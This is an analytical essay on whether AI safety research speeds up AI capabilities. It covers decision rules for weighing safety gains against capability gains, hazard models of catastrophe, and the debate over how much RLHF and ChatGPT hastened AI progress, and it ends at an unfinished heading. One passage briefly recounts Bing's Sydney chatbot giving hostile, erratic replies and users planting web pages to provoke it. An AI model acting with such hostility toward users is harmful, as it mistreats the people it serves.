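For judging a single paper, a controlled comparison is better. Researchers train or modify the same model with and without the method, keep everything else the same and run both sets of tests. The OpenAI experiment used this design, with the same amount of computing for both models. Holding computing constant matters because a method that reaches the same scores with less computing is also a capability gain, which researchers can express as days of progress saved. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant can isolate a safety gain, but they consider it a weak norm because later researchers tend to abandon it once a metric becomes popular. They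 prefer metrics that exclude accuracy by design. Their worry is about a whole field over time, but someone reading a finished paper can check whether the team held the model constant.

Even a controlled comparison can miss a small side effect on capabilities. On a test with 500 questions, the score of a model that gets 70% right has a standard error of about 2 points, which is too large to tell apart two models that differ by one point. If the models' errors were independent, it would take about 17,000 questions for a one-point difference to equal two standard errors. Both models answer the same questions, which reduces the number needed, but a report of "no significant change" on one small test is still weak evidence that there was no side effect.

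The measured side effect also depends on which capability tests are used. Among chat models, scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, had a correlation of only 61.5% with the overall capabilities score, compared with more than 80% for the other 11 benchmarks. A method could therefore improve mathematics without changing most other scores. A careful team would report several capability tests, including some for the skills its training data is most likely to improve.

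### Can measurement separate safety from capabilities?

Some researchers doubt that anyone can separate safety research from capabilities research. The post *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* asked people to stop deliberately pushing the frontier, but accepted that much alignment research might be entangled with capabilities. One commenter argued that deep learning makes the two hard to separate and that insisting on separation would constrain safety research.

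Hendrycks agreed that safety and capabilities are hard to separate by conceptual analysis, but replied that "empirically they can be separated by measurement". Researchers can record a general score, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks, and a safety score, such as success at detecting trojans, and see which a method changes. Hendrycks said that several areas of safety research have no capability externalities by this test. In Hendrycks's view, the alternative is to trust researchers who say they have privately weighed the harms and benefits, which is unreliable because intuitions in the field often fail.

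Measuring the capability side effect is a good answer to the claim that safety and capabilities are always inseparable, since one method that improves only safety is enough to refute it. It also turns a general dispute into a question about each method. For some methods, the measurement will show that the two improve together. RLHF, for instance, made Anthropic's larger models less harmful and also better at ordinary language tasks.

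The side effect can also depend on the size of the model. RLHF made Anthropic's small models worse at such tasks, so a team that had tested only those would have reported a loss of capabilities. Most academic researchers cannot afford to train the largest models, so they may miss the effect that matters most.

None of these tests can detect capability gains from other people's later use of a paper's ideas, which is the usual worry about interpretability research. Such a gain would appear only in the results of whoever used the idea, and a company that keeps its training methods secret may never publish a comparison that shows it.

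## How should a safety gain be weighed against a capability gain?

A controlled comparison measures a method's safety gain S and its capability gain C. If S is positive and C is zero, the method clearly helps. If both are positive, as in the OpenAI experiment, the verdict depends on how the reader weighs S against C.

### Three rules

Researchers have suggested three ways to do it:

ratio rule: prefer the result with the higher S / C

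difference rule: prefer the result with the higher S − X × C

minimal-externality rule: accept a result only if C is close to 0, then prefer the higher S

X is the number of units of safety progress needed to make up for one unit of capability gain. If X is zero, side effects don't matter. If X is very large, the difference rule works like the minimal-externality rule.

Christiano proposed the difference rule in the exchange with Hendrycks that followed ChatGPT's release, and measured C by how much a result hastens powerful AI. In his example, result A provides 1 unit of safety and no capability gain, while result B provides 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capability. A unit of safety and a unit of capability take similar amounts of labour to discover.

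| Rule | Result A (1 safety, 0 capability) | Result B (10 safety, 1 capability) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 1/0, unlimited | 10 | A |
| Difference | 1 | 10 − X | B if X is below 9 |
| Minimal externality | Accepted | Rejected | A |

Christiano prefers B. The ratio rule chooses A because the rule ignores the size of the gains. A would still win if its safety gain were only a thousandth of a unit, because its capability gain is zero and the rule treats any positive number divided by zero as larger than B's ratio of 10. The rule also fails for methods that make a model less capable, such as adversarial training, because a negative C makes the ratio negative however large the safety gain is.

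The example is convincing only if a researcher must choose between A and B. A researcher who could produce ten results like A with the effort that B takes would get the same safety gain with no side effect, and every rule would favour doing so. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much good safety work without side effects is available. Hendrycks and Mazeika think there is plenty, whereas Christiano expects much of the work on present-day problems to have side effects.

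### Raising the world's ratio

The ratio rule ranks results but does not tell a researcher whether a single result is good enough to pursue. One natural test is whether the result raises the ratio of safety to capability for the whole world. Suppose the world has so far accumulated a total of W units of safety and K units of capability. A new result raises the ratio when

(W + S) / (K + C) > W / K

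Multiplying out gives W × K + S × K > W × K + W × C. The term W × K cancels, which leaves S × K > W × C. For any result with a positive capability gain, this means

S / C > W / K

So a result raises the world's ratio exactly when its own ratio is higher than the world's.

Approving any paper that raises the world's ratio of safety to capability is a very permissive test if safety is far behind. For example, if the world has 100 units of safety and 5,000 of capability, its ratio is 0.02. A paper that adds 1 unit of safety and 40 of capability has a ratio of 0.025, which raises the world's ratio to about 0.02004. The paper would pass, even though most people would call it a capabilities paper.

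The test is equivalent to the difference rule with X set to the world's ratio. With X at 0.02, the paper scores 1 − 0.02 × 40 = 0.2, which is positive. Oddly, the test allows more capability gain per unit of safety the further safety falls behind. If the world had only 10 units of safety, its ratio would be 0.002, and a paper could add 400 units of capability for 1 of safety and still pass.

### Passing the test and still doing harm

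A commenter on Vanessa Kosoy's post *Needed: AI infohazard policy* (2020) made a better argument for this kind of test. (An infohazard is information that can do harm if it spreads.) The commenter pictured AI development as a race to two thresholds, one for the amount of alignment progress that makes powerful AI safe and one for the amount of capability that makes it dangerous. Nobody knows where the thresholds are, and one paper adds little to either total, so the commenter argued that researchers should publish a result only if its ratio of alignment progress to capability progress is better than the ratio for all *future* research.

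To see why, suppose the rest of the world produces r units of safety for every unit of capability. A paper with capability gain C brings the danger threshold C units closer. The world then skips C units of capability research, and also the r × C units of safety research that would have come with it. When capability reaches the threshold, the amount of safety has changed by

S − r × C

This is the difference rule again, with X now defined as the safety progress the world loses when advanced AI arrives sooner. A paper with exactly the average ratio of safety gain to capability gain is neutral, because it brings both kinds of progress forward by the same amount of time.

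A reply under the same post pointed out that this reasoning applies to a single decision by someone whose other work doesn't count. Suppose a group publishes every year, adding 8 units of safety and almost no capability, while the rest of the world adds 2 units of safety and 100 of capability. One year the group has a weaker result, with 1 unit of safety and 20 of capability. Its ratio of 0.05 is higher than the rest of the world's 0.02, so it passes. But 20 units of capability is a fifth of a year's progress, and in that time the world and the group together would have produced 2 units of safety. Publishing would gain 1 unit of safety and lose 2, so the group should keep the result to itself.

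The group could fix the test by including its own work in the average, which is 0.1 here. The reply called this a somewhat confusing self-reference, since the standard for each paper depends on the group's other publication decisions. In practice, the best safety researchers should apply the strictest standard to their side effects, because they have the most to lose from a shorter timeline.

The reply then dropped the assumption that the world's progress is predictable and treated it as a random walk, in which each step varies by chance around an average direction. If the average direction leads to failure, success depends on chance variation, which needs time to add up. Suppose 100 steps remain, safety is on course to fall 10 units short, and chance moves the total by about 1 unit per step. The typical deviation over 100 steps is the square root of 100, or 10 units, so the probability of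 making up the shortfall is about 16%. Now suppose a large paper with exactly the average ratio replaces 19 of those steps. The expected shortfall is still 10 units, but the typical deviation falls to 9 and the probability to about 13%, so even an average paper does harm.

For an optimist, the same arithmetic gives the opposite result. If safety is on course to arrive in time, fewer steps leave less room for bad luck, so the average paper helps slightly. Two people who agree about a paper's safety and capability gains can therefore disagree about publishing it because one expects safety to arrive in time and the other doesn't.

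### The case for a stricter rule

Hendrycks accepts that the goal is to improve the ratio of safety gains to capability gains, but recommends that researchers try to minimize side effects on capabilities instead. The argument relies on a distinction from moral philosophy between a *criterion of rightness*, which is what makes a choice good, and a *decision procedure*, which is the method people should use to choose. The two can differ. For example, traffic law aims to prevent accidents, but a fixed speed limit works better than asking every driver to work out a safe speed.

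Hendrycks argues that safety researchers would be bad at working out the ratio because the effects are uncertain, incentives to build more capable models are strong, researchers want to believe in their own projects, and companies are under pressure from competitors. A rule that works for a few careful people might fail when thousands apply it. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts on research strategy, makes the same point about scale and lists minimal capability externalities as one of its three pillars. Hendrycks concedes that researchers won't always meet the standard, and that the preference for it may reflect an unusual aversion to risk.

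*Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a post from around the time of GPT-2, described a near-consensus that safety researchers need not worry much about advancing capabilities, because someone else would soon make the same advance. The writer mostly agreed, but knew of no one who had examined the question systematically and suspected that people believed the convenient answer because they wanted to continue their research. The post proposed that one to four people spend up to two years on the question if it proved tractable.

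Suppose each point of capability gain cancels X points of safety gain, and X is 4. Result A, which has no capability gain, scores 1. Result B, with an estimated safety gain of 10 and capability gain of 1, scores 10 − 4 = 6. If the team has overrated B's safety gain by a factor of two and underrated its capability gain by the same factor, the true gains are 5 and 2, and B's true score is 5 − 8 = −3. A strict rule of always choosing A avoids this loss but gives up 5 points whenever the estimates are right, so it does better on average only if the estimates are this wrong more than 56% of the time. If X is 8, the break-even chance falls to about 8%. The strict rule therefore makes sense if capability gains do a lot of harm, but it is wasteful if they do little.

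Christiano similarly replied that the question was quantitative and that people who emphasised capability side effects seldom offered numbers. He had not seen a reasonable rough calculation that supported their emphasis. He thought a strict rule against all work with such side effects resembled deontology, the view that some duties hold whatever the consequences, in a case where the usual arguments for such duties don't apply. In his view, following the rule would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays in the adoption of AI.

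Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, also argues that building RLHF systems teaches researchers skills they can use to align more capable ones. Proposals for aligning those systems, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, use the same technical ingredients as RLHF, especially learning from feedback that is expensive to collect. If safety researchers avoided every problem whose solution makes AI more useful, they might do no engineering at all and would then struggle to put their own proposals into practice. Christiano does not think this justifies all work on RLHF. Each project still needs an argument that it addresses an important failure, such as a model whose answers omit information it has.

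The argument about skills is good, but it does not cover all the work the strict rule allows. Finding trojans and detecting anomalies, two areas that Hendrycks considers free of capability externalities, take plenty of engineering. But researchers in those areas would not learn to train a large model on human judgements, the skill Christiano has in mind.

The two sides are closer on deliberate capability work. Some researchers argue that they must build more capable models to study their dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that safety researchers can leave this to the rest of the field, which already gives it plenty of attention, and study the models when they arrive. Christiano is sympathetic to this view, though not certain. The side effect is larger when capability is the aim, and most of the safety research that needs a stronger model can wait for one. A rule against incidental side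 effects, by contrast, would postpone some safety work forever.

### What could X be?

The race to two thresholds gives a first estimate. In this race, X is the amount of safety research the world does for each unit of capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. If the rest went to capabilities, and if computing is a fair substitute for Christiano's units of labour, X is 6/94, or about 0.06. A becomes the better choice when X reaches 9, which would require the world to do nine times as much safety research as capability research.

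This estimate leaves out other uses of time, such as governments passing laws and companies improving their security while AI progresses more slowly. It also leaves out the random walk, which adds a further loss when the outlook is poor. But these would have to matter about 140 times as much as the lost research to raise X from 0.06 to 9. Christiano, however, argues that progress would partly catch up later, which makes a delay worth less than it seems.

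Gan, an economist, wrote two other papers in 2026 that allow a more careful calculation. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models the period between the arrival of an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The *hazard* at each moment is the chance per month of an irreversible loss of control over AI. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.386.

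In the model, half of the hazard comes from having a dangerous system in use and builds up with every month that passes. The other half comes from each step to a stronger system and depends on how far developers advance, whatever their speed. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later hazard by the same proportion. A month's pause in capability research therefore has a benefit and a cost:

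value of a month = m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the remaining hazard and w is the hazard of using the current system for another month. At the start of the period, Gan puts m at 0.0861, A at 1.386 and w at 0.00235. The result is 0.117, so a one-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

Gan does not calculate an exchange rate for papers, but these figures imply one. Treat a paper that saves T months as the reverse of a pause. If it also adds safety knowledge S, it removes about S × A of hazard and adds about T × (m × A − w). Dividing the difference by A gives S − (m − w/A) × T, so

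X = m − w/A = 0.0861 − 0.0017 = 0.084 per month saved

This is almost the same as m. A paper that brings AI forward by a month therefore makes up for the lost time if it adds about as much safety knowledge as the lab's whole safety effort produces in a month. A paper that brings AI forward by a day needs to add about as much as that effort produces in a day.

X also changes over time. The value of a month falls over the period and becomes negative after month 15.9 of 18. By then the existing system is already dangerous and little later hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, so arriving sooner is safer. This assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout. If stronger models made it three times as productive by the end, and half the early knowledge became obsolete along the way, the best time to begin a 12-month pause would be month 9.2.

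### How much the models can show

Few of the inputs are measurements. Several come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | Judgement of the AI Futures Project |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Judgement of the AI Futures Project |
| Probability if regulators cap each company's risk | 40% | Judgement of the AI Futures Project; Gan assumes that the cap works like a 12-month pause at the start |
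| Division of computing | 50% capabilities, 5% safety, 45% customers | Assumption |
| Growth of computing | Doubles every 6 months | Assumption |
| Timing of the hazard | Three quarters in the upper half of the capability scale | Assumption |
| Effect of a month of safety research | Removes 8.3% of later hazard | Fitted to the 40% judgement |

The value in the last row matters most for X, and it isn't based on evidence about safety research. Gan chose it so that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If the AI Futures Project had written 60% instead, the same method would give about 3.6% a month, and X would fall from 0.084 to about 0.035. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms.

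X is much less sensitive to the overall level of risk. Forecasters disagree widely about that level, and Gan mentions estimates from 5% to 75%. But if the whole hazard shrinks in proportion, A and w shrink together and X stays the same. An optimist and a pessimist about AI could therefore agree on the exchange rate, although the pessimist would care more about getting it right.

The value of X also depends on who is choosing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan models three companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. If one rule bound all three, they would accept a month's delay whenever it removed at least 0.0025 of cumulative hazard. A company deciding for itself while racing the other two would require about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Each company counts just a third of the hazard it adds, which explains only 0.005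 of the difference. Competition for the prize explains the other 0.075.

This supports Hendrycks's concern about competition, since researchers inside a racing company are likely to adopt its view of what a month is worth. But Gan set the strength of the contest so that the model's companies would spend half their computing on capability research. The 33 is therefore the gap that would explain such a race under the model's other assumptions, and it is weak evidence of how much real companies value a head start. The model also doesn't always favor delay. If safety research produces no knowledge, a slower pace only prolongs the danger, and neither the companies nor a common rule would choose it.

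In the paper on allocating computing, Gan considers capability side effects directly, imagining a regulator who must decide how to divide a lab's computing before learning how safety research works. The regulator minimises the probability of catastrophe while limiting both the services that customers lose and the delay to AI progress. Gan considers 13 versions of how safety research might work, and in three of them it also advances capabilities. In the main case, the regulator's worst result is 5.9 percentage points more risk than an informed regulator would have accepted. Learning in advance whether safety research advances capabilities would remove that excess, but learning whether it is unproductive would not reduce it.

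This argument supports measuring side effects but doesn't show that they are harmful. In that model, safety work that also advances capabilities causes less delay and costs customers less, so an informed regulator could do more of it. The comparison also assumes that the regulator can measure side effects for free and without error.

The largest unknown for any particular paper is how much sooner it brings powerful AI. In comments under the RLHF post, Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while a critic guessed 8 to 16. Applying the rate of 0.084 a month to 2022 is a stretch, because Gan's model starts at a much later stage of AI. If the rate did apply, the release would have needed to come with safety knowledge that cut all later hazard by 2–7% on Christiano's figures, or 14–27% on the critic's.

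## How much did research on learning from human feedback speed up AI?

In an early 2023 argument over whether developing RLHF had done more harm than good, Christiano guessed that the speedup was one to four weeks, while Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) aimed to train AI systems on goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the clip that looked better. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the system trained on those predictions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, gave the gap between people's values and AI systems'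 objectives as a reason for the work. They also listed ten earlier studies, going back to 2011, that had trained systems on human ratings or rankings. Their advance was to make the idea work with large neural networks on much harder tasks.

Christiano also hoped that a working example of training AI on human judgements would let people move on to harder alignment problems. Most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to use such expensive data.

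In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, the model wrote continuations of stories that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. The model did less well at summarising, because it learned to copy whole sentences from the text. The researchers hoped to make reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks". They also noted that Böhm and colleagues had trained a summariser on human ratings at about the same time.

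In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues got better results by instructing and checking their raters more closely. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The researchers were again motivated partly by concern about misaligned AI in the longer term.

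In 2022 OpenAI's alignment team extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that raters preferred the answers of the team's 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. This was a large gain in usefulness but a much smaller one in general capabilities, since the same training lowered scores on several reading and translation tests until the team adjusted the procedure.

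A different team at OpenAI built ChatGPT. Its leader, John Schulman, was a specialist in reinforcement learning who had turned to language models after GPT-3. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told BG2Pod that OpenAI released it as a free demo and planned to take it down after a month.

### Ten billion dollars

Christiano argued in a post on RLHF that the method had so far mattered little to AI companies' revenue. Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He wrote that most of that success came from RLHF, and that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value.

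Christiano first took this as a claim mainly about OpenAI, and thought it unreasonable. Habryka meant the whole industry, and put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, of which about $100 billion went to startups and other new organisations and the rest was spending inside large companies. The sum is then simple:

10 / 500 = 2%

10 / 200 = 5%

Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of that size. He guessed that it would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. As a rough check, if progress rose in proportion to spending, 2–5% more money would add 1 to 2.6 weeks of progress in a year. Extra money usually adds less than that, because people duplicate each other's work and new staff take time to train.

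Habryka's estimate is at least four times as high, even though the two agreed about the amount of money. First, Habryka expected money that ChatGPT attracted to go more directly towards general AI than the average dollar, and so gave it three to five times the weight, which raised the estimate from one to two weeks to 3 to 10. Habryka also saw a small chance that the race between Google and Microsoft would make a very large difference, which raised the estimate to 8 to 16 weeks.

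The dollar figures were also guesses. Habryka reasoned that AI investment might vary by 50% from year to year and that half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products took off. ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of that to have added $10 billion. Christiano pointed out that when effects are independent, their squares add rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate causes could each be worth $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². This correction helped Habryka's case, because it makes $10 billion a fairly ordinary effect for a major product.

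The total is just as uncertain. Another reader calculated that $50 billion of spending by one company would pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment, a large part of the workforce of a firm like Google. That reader suggested $50 billion for all the big companies together. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new organisations gives $150 billion, which brings ChatGPT's share up to about 7%. Habryka later raised the $10 billion figure for ChatGPT by half, after news that it had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months. Nobody seems to have since compared these guesses with what companies spent.

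### Would ordinary training have done as well?

The figures so far are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano thought it would have done about as well with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good example conversations. He thought ChatGPT surprised the public mainly because it was free, easy to use and built for conversation, and because few people had noticed how good language models had become.

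Some evidence comes from comparing two models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and on model outputs that reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. A reader who had given text-davinci-002 some small Turing tests was unimpressed, but found ChatGPT far better at dialogue on the day it came out. Neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may have used different data for the two models, and ChatGPT could apparently keep track of longer conversations. Text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings, so the comparison is partly between two ways of using human feedback.

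In the InstructGPT experiments, which give cleaner evidence, raters preferred the full 175-billion-parameter model 73% of the time over a version of the same size trained only on demonstrations. That difference is more than modest, and it counts against Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well as learning from human feedback.

But the weaker model had learned from only one round of demonstrations. Schulman told Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that a single round of human-written examples would not have been enough to make ChatGPT. He thought a team without reinforcement learning could have got "pretty close", with some difficulty, by using several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers. He also thought an earlier instruction-following model would have come fairly close with a chat interface, although it was worse at recognising what it didn't know.

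MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) fits Christiano's view that the chat format accounted for much of ChatGPT's success. In it, Schulman says that ChatGPT scored about the same as its predecessors on standard benchmarks but was easier to use, and his colleague Liam Fedus says that adding conversational data made a big difference. Since the model before ChatGPT had also been trained with RLHF, their account doesn't show how well a chatbot would have done without it.

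Habryka found the missing example in the chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in February 2023. The chatbot called itself Sydney and soon became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that the result was commercially unviable, whereas ChatGPT had withstood months of users trying to make it misbehave. Another participant replied that the problem was Microsoft's poor supervised training. Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though both were trained without reinforcement learning from a reward model. Branwen added that Sydney could search the web, so users could plant pages to provoke it.

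According to Schulman, OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 went through the full RLHF procedure for following instructions, yet they still made things up and sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs". Erratic behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a developer skipped RLHF. Sydney was a careless launch that failed, so it is also weak evidence of what a careful team could have done with supervised training.

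RLHF probably made ChatGPT significantly more reliable, though a determined team could probably have achieved much of that gain by other means. If RLHF deserves half the credit for the release, the two guesses imply that it sped up AI by between half a week and eight weeks. Both figures should be lower because a decent substitute was available.

### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano argued that other developers would have adopted RLHF once enough money depended on it, and that Schulman would have built it, or something equally good, without the earlier safety work. Habryka was unconvinced, because no lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system by the time ChatGPT appeared, apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. He also thought that Schulman cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would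 speed up commercial AI.

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano from a London AI safety company, argues more generally that few researchers were working at the cutting edge before ChatGPT, so improvements that look obvious afterwards could go unused for a long time. Schulman later made a remark that supports this. According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of a 2025 podcast, he believes that with full hindsight a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, in 2018 or 2019. This is one person's view in hindsight, but if he is right, the field overlooked a feasible product for about three years.

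GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If Christiano was right that the public would have discovered how good language models were by then at the latest, ChatGPT brought the wave of attention forward by at most 15 weeks. It would have brought powerful AI forward by less, because chips and data centres still take time to build. Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks therefore holds only if the race between Google and Microsoft had a lasting effect. This limit applies to ChatGPT and not to RLHF, since GPT-4 also used RLHF.

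### The side effects of a whole field

Christiano also guessed that between 2017 and 2020 he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not the top ten, and that he added a few tenths of a percent to the pace of progress. Over four years, 0.3% is about 4.4 days, consistent with his conclusion that he brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

For safety research in general, Christiano guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. He thought even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, because each added researcher contributes less and progress also depends on computing power. He expected safety researchers to have a smaller effect because they are not trying to speed up progress.

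In a comment under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, he turned this into a formula:

side effect as a share of the value of safety work = A × B × C

Christiano estimated that safety researchers make up 1–10% of AI researchers, and that a safety researcher who ignores side effects speeds up capabilities 10% as much as someone working on capabilities directly. He also estimated that it takes 10 months of safety progress to make up for losing one month before powerful AI arrives. If safety researchers are 10% of the field, each month they would bring capabilities forward by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 months, which is as bad as losing 0.1 months of safety progress. The side effect would cancel 10% of the benefit of their work, or 1% if they are 1% of the field.

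B matters most, because Christiano believed that others in the safety community put it at 1 or even 10. With C at 10, the side effect cancels these shares of the benefit:

| | B = 0.1 | B = 1 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| A = 10% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

Christiano agreed that side effects would deserve some thought if B were 1 and would be a major consideration in choosing projects if B were 10. But his value for C seems harsh. In Gan's model of the last stage of AI development, losing a month does about as much harm as a month of safety research does good, so C is close to 1 and every figure in the table falls by a factor of ten.

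One critic questioned whether safety researchers are only a tenth as good at advancing capabilities as people who are trying to. The critic thought some of the most valuable ideas come from people worried about safety, because they are unusually good at imagining powerful AI and look for designs more interesting than a bigger network. The critic's main example was RLHF. Christiano answered that clever ideas have mattered much less than spending money on larger models. He said that when people who cared about safety did speed up AI, they mostly did so deliberately, above all by training GPT-3.

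Christiano's estimate of his own effect fits badly with a B of 10%. If his contribution of 0.3% were a tenth of the average capabilities researcher's, the average would be 3%, and the whole field would have consisted of about 33 people. If the field had 10,000 people, the average contribution would be 0.01%, and Christiano's would be 30 times the average, which is 300 times what a B of 10% implies. His estimate overstates the side effect of RLHF because part of his contribution came from deliberate work on language models, but probably not by a factor of 300.

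A single exception shows that the average depends on rare successes, though it does not refute the average. If 99 safety researchers out of 100 have a B of 0.1 and the other has a B of 30, the average is about 0.4, four times Christiano's guess. With A at 10% and C at 10, side effects would then cancel 40% of the benefit of safety work, and that one person would account for about three quarters of the loss. Asking which projects could become the next RLHF is therefore more useful than setting a rule for everyone.

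The formula is harder to apply to a single project. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a forum post, adapts it to one publication by comparing how many people would use the work for safety and for capabilities, how much progress each group would make, and how much that progress matters. The author conceded that hard numbers are "essentially impossible to conjure" and later endorsed the post less strongly.

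### Do small gains grow?

Conjecture objected that even small gains can have large effects because AI progress looks exponential, so an early gain could compound and bring a catastrophe much closer. It illustrated this with a graph in which a slightly higher curve reaches the danger level far sooner.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that the increase in the graph was anything but small, since it equalled a third to a half of the time left. Exponential growth does not magnify a head start measured in time. If capability grows as C₀ × e^(kt), a sudden gain of a fraction j multiplies it by 1 + j, which is the same as moving the whole curve earlier by

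ln(1 + j) / k

If capability doubles every year, a 2% gain brings every later level forward by about ten days, whether the gain comes now or in ten years. Under faster growth, a gain still brings all later levels forward equally, as long as the speed of progress depends only on the current level. The time saved equals the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same gain.

Conjecture could still be right if a capability gain has other effects, such as attracting investors who would otherwise have stayed away, as Habryka thought ChatGPT had done. Christiano expected the speedup to be only partial, because adding computing power and training new researchers take time however impressive AI looks. He found it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year.

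### Reinforcement learning since ChatGPT

Christiano had predicted that RLHF would matter more to companies over time, and reinforcement learning in general has. When Schulman spoke to Patel in 2024, most of the computing still went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. But the GPT-4 of that time was rated about 100 points above the original, so it would win about 64% of direct comparisons between the two. Schulman attributed most of the difference to training after pretraining.

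Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, then made this later training much more important. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, OpenAI's former head of research, Bob McGrew, describes the rapid progress from a preview of the company's first such model, o1, to o3 about six months later. OpenAI's reasoning team grew from a dozen people to more than 300, according to Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*, an interview with Ashvin Nair, who worked on both models. Some developers now start from someone else's pretrained model. The software company Cursor made its coding model Composer by further training an openly available model, including with reinforcement learning, and Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* rates Composer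 among the best at coding.

None of these accounts gives a percentage. No developer seems to have published the share of a current model's ability that comes from reinforcement learning, and that share would vary from task to task. Nair says the gains do not extend beyond the kinds of task a model trains on.

Much of this training also differs from RLHF because it uses verifiable tasks, where a program can check the result, such as a sum or a piece of code. It therefore needs neither human raters nor a model of their preferences. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a 2026 set of slides from RLHF Book, treats training on human preferences and training on verifiable tasks as separate steps. Training on verifiable tasks still applies reinforcement learning to a pretrained language model, an approach with mixed origins. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge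 that researchers were already using automatic scores to train translation and summarisation systems in 2015. Schulman created PPO, the algorithm in OpenAI's RLHF papers, and Nair came to reasoning models from robotics and an internship during OpenAI's project to master the video game Dota.

The safety researchers' 2019 project left OpenAI with new infrastructure for reinforcement learning on large language models, and OpenAI went on to release the first prominent reasoning model. McGrew says that Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had the technique within months. That shows how quickly rivals can copy a method, but not how long they would have taken to find it themselves.

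Events since 2023 support Habryka's view that reinforcement learning was a bottleneck for commercial AI, and Christiano underrated how soon that would matter. But they also support Christiano's view that safety research was to blame for less of the speed-up than Habryka thought. Capabilities researchers had their own reasons to train models on problems with checkable answers, and they could have done so without research on human preferences. Safety researchers may have hastened the engineering at OpenAI, but nobody seems to have estimated how many weeks that saved.

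## Can a paper's capability side effects be predicted before it is published?

Most of the argument about RLHF came after it had changed the industry, so the estimates were explanations more than predictions. Interpretability is a better test of foresight because researchers forecast its side effects in 2022 and 2023, when the field was small, and enough has happened since to check some of their forecasts.

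Hendrycks wrote around 2023 that interpretability had produced "pretty much zero capabilities externalities", and challenged a critic to name one substantial advance that it had decisively influenced. Others, including the research group Convergence Analysis in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023), expected engineers to use interpretability to design better models. The paper quoted the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who thought that if interpretability succeeded, it would lead to serious capability improvements before it made anyone safe.

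### Hungry Hungry Hippos

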